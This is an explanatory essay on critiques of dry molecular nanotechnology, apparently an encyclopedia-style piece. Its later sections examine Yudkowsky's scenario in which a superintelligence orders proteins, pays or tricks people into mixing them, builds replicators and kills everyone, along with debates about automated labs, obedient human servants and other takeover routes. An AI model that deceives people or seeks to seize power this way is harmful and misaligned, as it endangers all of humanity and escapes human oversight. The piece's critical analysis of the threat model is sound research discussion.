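Advocates have long had an answer to the objection about the arm. Freitas and Merkle quote Drexler's 1981 argument that thermal vibrations are a modest fraction of the distance between atoms. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* describes an arm of a few million atoms, 100 nanometres long, that should hold its tip steady to within a small fraction of an atom's width.

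Jones agreed that *Nanosystems* calculates this correctly. He said the calculation was necessary for showing that the machines could work, but not obviously sufficient, because it covers only the tip of one positioning device. A factory has many parts that must fit together while all of them shake, including the mountings. The simulations he had seen held some atoms fixed in space, which no real mounting could do.

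The table shows how much this can matter. Suppose ten parts, each with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, sit end to end between the workpiece and the tool. Each part would pass the test on its own. But each bears the whole force and their stretches add up, so the chain has a stiffness of only 1 newton per metre and fails the test.

A designer can make the parts thicker or brace them against each other, so this doesn't prove that such a machine is impossible. But the designer has to account for stiffness across the whole machine. Jones asked for simulations of a reasonably complex mechanism at a realistic temperature, with its supports also free to move.

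### Friction and the missing motor

Sticking and friction already ruin many devices at the micrometre scale. Jones accepted that clean diamond should slide easily, but where he could compare the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* with detailed simulations, the estimates were much too low. Energy leaks from the intended motion into random vibrations of the atoms, or heat, which makes the parts less stable.

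Hall replied that a designer can choose shapes in which the useful motion hardly disturbs those vibrations. He thought efficiencies well over 99 percent were possible, though he said a bad design would overheat in milliseconds. David Forrest, president of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, pointed to measurements of extremely low friction between nested carbon nanotubes. This was one of the few pieces of experimental evidence either side offered.

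Even a 1 percent loss to friction is a lot at the speeds advocates had in mind. Hall spoke of machines with a million to a billion times the power density of large ones. A car engine delivers about 1 watt per cubic centimetre. At a million times that, a 1 percent loss would heat solid diamond by nearly 6 degrees every millisecond unless something carried the heat away. Running the machine slower would help, since this kind of drag is lower at lower speeds. Friction is therefore a bigger problem for Drexler's claims about output than for the possibility of dry machines.

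The motor in *Nanosystems* is electrostatic and moves charge around a rotor, much like a Van de Graaff generator running backwards. Jones found the idea ingenious but unfinished. The rotor picks up its charge from contacts between different conducting materials. Drexler had not specified these materials, and metals tend to have unstable surfaces. The electrons also have to tunnel across a tiny gap. Tunnelling current changes about tenfold for every 0.1 nanometres, so a wobble of 0.02 nanometres changes it by more than half.

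Forrest's counterexample was an electrostatic motor that Alex Zettl and colleagues had built, with a gold rotor turning on nested nanotubes. It shows that such a motor can run, though it is far larger than Drexler's and nobody placed its atoms individually. Hall preferred a design with fixed charges on the rotor and a changing voltage on electrodes around it, which would avoid charging the rotor through a gap. When an audience member asked for a circuit, Hall could only describe the principle in words. He said he and Drexler were still discussing the details.

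### Getting molecules into the vacuum

Dry machines need an interior free of stray molecules, because a single water or oxygen molecule in the wrong place could react with a tool or jam a bearing. But a factory also has to take in raw materials and let out products, and Jones observed that anyone who has worked with a vacuum system knows the connections to the outside cause the trouble.

Drexler's answer is the sorting rotor, a wheel with pockets shaped to fit one kind of molecule. Molecules outside bump around until the right one falls into a pocket, and the wheel then turns and carries it inside. Advocates cite the pumps in cell membranes as evidence that such selection is possible, but Jones replied that those pumps work because they flex, and that a cell can tolerate mistakes. He asked for a molecular design of a stiff valve that would keep out water and oxygen completely.

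Using several rotors in a row could make up for each one's imperfect filtering. A kilogram of acetylene contains about 2 × 10²⁵ molecules. If one in a million is an impurity, and each rotor passes one impurity in a thousand, seven rotors would probably let none through. This assumes that the rotors fail independently and that someone can design a pocket that selective. One reader of Soft Machines also suggested purifying the feedstock by ordinary means first. That would work better for a factory than for a medical device, which has to operate in blood.

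Forrest conceded that hydrogen would still seep through diamond-like walls and that cosmic rays would occasionally knock out a part. He also admitted that his scheme for keeping contamination out assumed the ability to build with atomic precision already existed, an advantage the first dry factory would not have.

Progress on the challenges has been poor. In the interview that Foresight Institute excerpted, Jones said that Nanorex's software had brought some progress on surfaces, noise and friction, but that this seemed to have stopped around 2008. He knew of no progress on the motor or the valve. Foresight's James Lewis, who supports the dry programme, agreed that the issues remained largely unanswered. This does not show that they can't be answered, and hardly anyone had funding to work on them.

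### From wet to dry

Jones's sixth challenge was to find a route from present technology to the first dry machines. Freitas and Merkle want to build these directly, with microscope tips in a vacuum. Drexler has preferred since 1981 to start with designed proteins, use them to build better machines, and continue until the machines are dry. Jones likes the early part of this plan, which is close to his own research programme. But the plan ends in a move from wet machines to dry ones, whose environments and design philosophies are incompatible, and Jones wrote of this move, "I simply don't see how it could happen."

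A protein machine would have difficulty making the first diamond-like gear. The protein needs water to work, and it relies on random motion to bring its materials. Water would destroy the reactive tools that Freitas and Merkle designed for diamond, a problem that was also half of Smalley's argument. Someone would have to either make stiff parts in water or get soft machines to work outside it. Moriarty thought the biological route was even less likely to succeed than the direct one.

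Drexler did not give up the destination. In *Radical Abundance* (2013), in a line quoted by Kirkus Reviews, he still wrote that advanced nanomachines can closely resemble industrial machinery. But in a report from the same year, Drexler and Pamlin (2013), in *Nano-solutions for the 21st century*, replaced the single crossing with a ladder:

1. Existing chemistry, biotechnology and chip-making supply the parts.
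2. Self-assembly joins them into larger structures. DNA frameworks can already offer hundreds of distinct attachment points, although more than 10 percent typically have visible defects.
3. Artificial machines like ribosomes make tougher polymers than proteins. Later machines position their building blocks mechanically, and work with ceramics, metals and semiconductors.
4. Large arrays of these machines make parts for factories that assemble full-sized products.

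Mechanical guidance would gradually replace self-assembly, and each generation would build stiffer parts for the next. This is a fair answer to Jones's point about design philosophies, since a machine can be partly soft and partly stiff. Drexler and Pamlin also wanted scaffolds that direct the growth of inorganic crystals, and listed compatibility with water among the criteria for judging new methods. Hard materials can form in water, as shells and bones do.

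The move from wet to dry conditions is a bigger problem. It happens within the third rung, between the ribosome-like machines and the mechanical ones. Drexler and Pamlin say that the mechanical machines will need more capable components and assembly methods, but they do not give a sequence of reactions or say when the water must be removed.

Drexler's 2015 printer is the most concrete proposal since then. It covers part of the third rung, because it places building blocks at chosen sites while working in solution. It does not show how to make a diamond-like part or move production into a vacuum. About a year earlier, Lewis had written for the Foresight Institute that nobody had published a detailed path from DNA machines to precise control of covalent bonds, and from there to nanofactories, and the printer does not supply all of that path.

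The early steps of Drexler's route have become much easier. In AI Prospects' *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he argues that AI systems such as AlphaFold have removed the main obstacle to his 1981 plan, which was that people could not reliably design proteins. He still expects a long chain of developments, with several more generations of materials and devices. Better protein design also helps Jones's programme, which does not need to move on to machines that work outside water.

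Some designers have decided to stay with wet systems. In *Engineering Wet Programmable Nanosystems* (2026), a blogger proposes keeping some of the abilities Drexler wanted while giving up control over individual bonds. The recent carbon-on-silicon experiments start in a vacuum, so they don't have to move from wet to dry conditions. If that work leads to a dry factory, Jones's sixth challenge will no longer matter to Freitas and Merkle, but it will still apply to any plan that begins with proteins, including the one Yudkowsky attributes to a superintelligence.

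## Nanotechnology in arguments about AI takeover

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued since the 2000s that a superintelligence could start with proteins, build advanced molecular machines within days, and then kill everyone. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. His scenario answers the common objection that AI isn't dangerous because a computer program can't physically act on the world.

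### How the scenario developed

Yudkowsky (2008) set out an early version in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in an Oxford collection on global catastrophes. He imagined an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person and wants tools that are similarly fast. It works out how proteins fold, designs new ones, orders them from commercial laboratories, and pays or tricks someone into mixing them. The proteins form a "wet" nanosystem that, like a ribosome, takes instructions. The AI uses this system to build a series of better ones until it has molecular nanotechnology. The chapter uses "wet" in its usual sense but does not call the final machines dry. Yudkowsky guessed that the whole process would take about a week, or some 19,000 years of thinking time for the AI. He added that if he had that long to think, he would perhaps find a better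 way.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, later called the final machines "diamondoid bacteria". They would live on sunlight and on carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air, spread around the world, enter people's blood and strike everywhere at once. "Bacteria" here means that they would be tiny and copy themselves, though they would not be actual bacteria, and "diamondoid" means stiff and densely bonded.

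*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), by a pseudonymous computational physicist, traced the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" to a September 2021 tweet by Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky commented under titotal's post that he now mostly said "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people worry that nobody knows how to build a diamond lattice. The new name is not much better, since ordinary bacteria are also full of covalent bonds.

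Yudkowsky and Nate Soares left the scenario out of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, MIRI's online supplement, makes the case for it instead. The supplement uses "dry" for machines that can operate in the open air, whereas the machinery in Drexler's factory sits in a sealed vacuum. A weapon that feeds on air could not stay in one protected place as a factory can.

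### What "lower bound" means

Yudkowsky calls the scenario a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, because a human thought of it and a much smarter mind should be able to do at least as well. He also relies on the cautious assumptions in Drexler's *Nanosystems*. MIRI gives the example of computers made of sliding diamond rods, which Drexler chose because they were easier to analyse in 1992 than electronic ones. Four years later, Drexler and Merkle estimated that a better design would give off 10,000 times less heat per operation.

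But Drexler was being cautious about how well a finished machine would perform, not about whether anyone could make it, and a plan sets a lower bound only if it would work. Cautious assumptions can also distort an estimate. Freitas once estimated that solar-powered replicators could black out the sky in less than three days, but MIRI concedes that his figures mix assumptions that are cautious in different directions. It thinks the true minimum time for consuming the biosphere might be three hours or thirty days.

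For the scenario to work, an AI has to design working wet machines and use them to build dry ones. The dry machines then have to overpower living things, and the AI has to do all this before anyone stops it.

### Designing the wet machines

In 2008, nobody could reliably predict how a protein would fold, and critics doubted that even a superintelligence could. AlphaFold 2 largely solved that problem in 2020. Designing a protein that does a particular job is harder, but progress has also been fast. In 2025, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published enzymes it had designed from scratch on a computer. The best was about as efficient as a typical natural enzyme, though on a test molecule that reacts easily. The same year, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI to write complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria, and 16 of about 300 worked.

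Yudkowsky was therefore right about the direction of progress earlier than most people. But the wet machine in his story is far more complicated than a single enzyme, because it has to read instructions and build many different things. The ribosome is the closest natural machine, and nobody has designed an equivalent from scratch. Ribosomes only link amino acids into chains, though Yudkowsky has called them "general assemblers". An AI could perhaps modify a ribosome instead of inventing an equivalent.

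If most designs fail, the AI needs several rounds of testing, and with deliveries taking three days, only two rounds fit in a week. A superintelligence would presumably get more designs right the first time than present systems do, but the one-week estimate holds only if almost all of them work.

### From proteins to diamond

Jones could see no way to get from wet machines to dry ones, and Drexler has published only part of a route. In answer, MIRI points out that some of the proteins ribosomes make are enzymes that help produce other materials, including lignin, the tough polymer in wood, and the mineral in bone. MIRI thinks it "almost certainly possible" for a genome to produce tiny arms that place single atoms. In its view, evolution would not have produced them because a partial arm is useless.

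This would explain why nature has no such arms, but it does not describe the chemistry they would need. Bone and lignin form in watery surroundings without an arm placing their atoms. Yudkowsky has suggested that an enzyme for making diamond might need only three things to go right at the same time, but did not say what they are. The physicist titotal asked how a protein machine would stop two reactive tools from sticking together, and why anyone would mount such a tool on a wobbly protein when a computer-controlled microscope could hold it steady.

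An AI could skip the wet stage and try to build dry nanotechnology directly. This option looks better now than it did in 2023, when titotal wrote that placing a single pair of carbon atoms had turned out to be too hard. Experimenters have since done it hundreds of times on silicon, though not on diamond, but they needed vacuum chambers, extreme cold and skilled staff. Yudkowsky's story uses proteins because an AI without hands can order them by email. An AI that started with microscopes instead would need a laboratory and much more human help.

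### Static cling

MIRI expects dry replicators to go through living cells like a lawnmower through grass. It says they have the advantage because covalent bonds hold diamond together, while something like static cling holds a folded protein in shape. Yudkowsky had been making this comparison for about fifteen years, and sometimes said that proteins are held together by van der Waals forces (the faint attraction between any atoms that touch) "rather than" covalent bonds.

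In a second post, titotal called this false, because covalent bonds hold a protein's chain together along its whole length, and much of the folding is due to hydrogen bonds, which are stronger than van der Waals forces. Some proteins, such as the keratin in horn, also have many covalent links between different parts of the chain. A protein that unfolds when heated can often refold as it cools, because its chain is still intact.

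Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the weakest links in a protein, just as a frame of steel beams joined with sticky tape is only as strong as the tape. In a footnote, MIRI now acknowledges the covalent chain and the extra links. I think titotal was right about the wording, but Yudkowsky was right that weak bonds make most folded proteins fragile.

His rule works less well for tissue, though. A strand in a fibre such as collagen has so many weak bonds along its length that a hard enough pull will snap its covalent chain before the strand slides out.

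It is unclear whether a diamond machine would beat a cell. Diamond is very hard, but it shatters under a hammer and resists cracking less well than wood. Soft-bodied parasites can get through flesh without being hard. A better argument for Yudkowsky's side is that hard objects can resist the immune system. White blood cells cannot digest long asbestos fibres, for example, and might also be unable to digest a diamond shell.

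### A vacuum that floats in the air

A chemistry blogger known as bhauth argues that such replicators could not work. With no liquid inside, their small parts would stick to each other. Building diamond requires a vacuum, because the reactive carbon involved would destroy any enzyme. But the vacuum would leak wherever the machine took anything in, and pumping it out again would use too much energy for the machine to compete with ordinary life. A replicator in a diamond shell also could not divide, because it would have no way to take the shell apart at low temperature.

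Some of these objections are stronger than others. A replicator would not have to divide, because it could build its copy in an extension of its own vacuum chamber. The carbon-on-silicon experiments controlled reactions by position alone, which contradicts bhauth's claim that controlled reactions need flexible, enzyme-like molecules. However, the experiments do not show that a machine could do the same while maintaining its own vacuum at room temperature.

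Taking carbon from the air would make the valve problem that Jones raised about factories much worse. Air contains about 500 oxygen molecules for every molecule of carbon dioxide. A solid diamond machine 1 micrometre across has about 180 billion carbon atoms, so it would have to keep out about 90 trillion oxygen molecules while collecting them. Five of Drexler's sorting rotors in a row could do that if each let through only one oxygen molecule in a thousand, but nobody has built such a rotor. Each carbon dioxide molecule also brings in two oxygen atoms, which the machine would have to strip off and expel without letting them react with its tools.

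If these machines did work, they would not need to reproduce unusually fast. MIRI suggests one doubling an hour. The bacterium *E. coli* can double in 20 minutes, and one strain of algae in just over two hours. Covering the Earth with a layer of machines 1 micrometre thick would take about 5 × 10²⁶ of them. A single machine could produce that many in 89 doublings, or less than four days at MIRI's suggested rate.

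By the same calculation, the algae would cover the Earth in little more than a week. They haven't, because other organisms eat them and they run short of nutrients such as iron. A dry replicator would be much more dangerous than algae only if it escaped both limits. A diamond structure might keep it from being eaten, and a machine made entirely from the elements in air would not run short of iron, but nobody has produced a complete design for such a machine.

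### How fast could an AI do it?

Forecasts of dry nanotechnology have a poor record. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive by 2010. In 2023, titotal thought it was at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it was possible at all.

AI would speed up this work, but titotal expected the need for experiments to limit how much. Accurate simulations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer and still rely on approximations. People have to order parts, prepare samples, maintain equipment and find out why experiments failed. An AI that used human staff would have to work at their pace. To do without them, it would first need an automated laboratory, which people would have to build, and titotal thought this would probably take more than a few years.

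The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied under the post that the important question was what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. He thought they could direct people like robot arms and get an automated laboratory built in a year or two. They would also have far more computing power, experiments and good ideas than human researchers have ever had. Nobody knows how much of each the problem needs, so he thought they could plausibly have enough.

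| | titotal | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| A self-copying diamondoid factory is possible in principle | 0 to 10% | About 80% |
| A self-copying machine better than existing life is possible in some material | Over 95% | About 95% |
| Superintelligences would build a powerful nanofactory of some kind | Probably not within a few years | About 50% |
| That nanofactory would be diamondoid | No figure given | About 5% |

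The two men's figures in the second row are similar, but Kokotajlo meant something dramatically more capable and programmable than life, while titotal meant anything more impressive than bacteria and viruses. Kokotajlo also called his 50 percent a wild guess. In the last row, even a defender of the scenario thought that superintelligences might well build powerful replicators, but very probably not the diamondoid ones in Yudkowsky's story.

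Several assumptions about AI in that exchange are now out of date. titotal considered only the next decade, assumed that AI would not rapidly improve itself, and said that AI had so far helped mainly with writing code and grant applications. AI agents now work in large teams, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and do a growing share of the research at leading AI companies. When Kokotajlo said there would probably be a million superintelligences by 2030, titotal called it "a very wild claim". It no longer looks wild, although no superintelligence exists yet.

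Simulation has also improved. In 2025, Microsoft researchers released Skala, a neural network that predicts the energy holding small molecules together to within about 4 kJ/mol. An error of that size in a reaction barrier would still make the predicted rate wrong by a factor of about five at room temperature.

The physical work has changed less, because people still have to prepare the samples and look after the microscopes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. If that applied to nanotechnology, the century of progress would include titotal's 60 years. But it would apply only if AI sped up the experiments as well as the thinking, and even then the work would take years rather than Yudkowsky's week.

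A project that long would be difficult to hide. Kokotajlo said he was not assuming secrecy, and imagined the superintelligences having "an obedient human nation of servants". titotal answered that some of the servants would warn the outside world, and that an AI able to control them so completely would hardly need nanotechnology. The second point seems right to me, because an AI that already commands a country has done much of the work of taking over without nanotechnology.

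### Does the takeover argument need dry machines?

People sympathetic to Yudkowsky's concerns have long doubted that this was a good example. *For FAI*, an earlier post on LessWrong, the forum he founded, complained that talk of cracking protein folding and making blocks of diamond glossed over the physics and set off "every crackpot alarm".

Readers of titotal's post argued over whether a bad example should make the conclusion less believable. One compared Yudkowsky to someone who keeps warning that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an engineer shows that the boilers are fine, the person says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. The reader argued that the warning might still be right, but listeners should trust it a little less. A defender replied that the real warning had always been about a saboteur on board, and the boilers were only one thing the saboteur might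 use. The critic answered that if ten suggested methods all failed, everyone would worry less about the saboteur, so the failure of one should make them worry slightly less.

The critic is right, but the size of the change in risk depends on the AI's other methods. Suppose an AI that wants to take over has a 50 percent chance of being able to do so with dry nanotechnology, and an independent 90 percent chance of being able to do so some other way. Its overall chance is 95 percent, and ruling out nanotechnology lowers this only to 90 percent. If the other methods had just a 20 percent chance, ruling it out would lower the total from 60 percent to 20 percent. People who already think a superintelligence would have many ways to win can therefore accept that dry nanotechnology won't work and hardly change their minds, while others can reasonably change theirs a lot.

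MIRI takes the first position. It says that its guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical" to the book's argument, and in the book's takeover story the AI has no general ability to build with atomic precision. The story includes an engineered virus, and some of Yudkowsky's defenders say that engineered microbes would be enough. Even bhauth, who thinks worrying about grey goo is a waste of time, does not deny that a superintelligent AI might have other ways to take over or kill most people. MIRI still thinks the most likely outcome is that a superintelligence invents something at least as powerful as nanotechnology.

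Microbes could do only part of what dry machines do in the scenario. *AGI Ruin* says an AI could gain overwhelming power "independent of human infrastructure". Dry replicators would kill people and also build whatever the AI needed afterwards. A disease would leave the AI with power stations, chip factories and mines that nobody was running. It would need robots that could maintain all of these and make more robots, or it would have to keep enough people alive and working. Building this robot workforce would probably take years and be visible, which would give people more chance to respond than they have in the week in Yudkowsky's scenario.

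In these arguments, dry nanotechnology also made a small lead decisive. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky imagined one AI inventing it six hours before a rival and using it to shut down the rival's research. If no technology gives the first AI such an advantage, several AIs of similar ability might keep each other in check for a time, although they might also cooperate against people.
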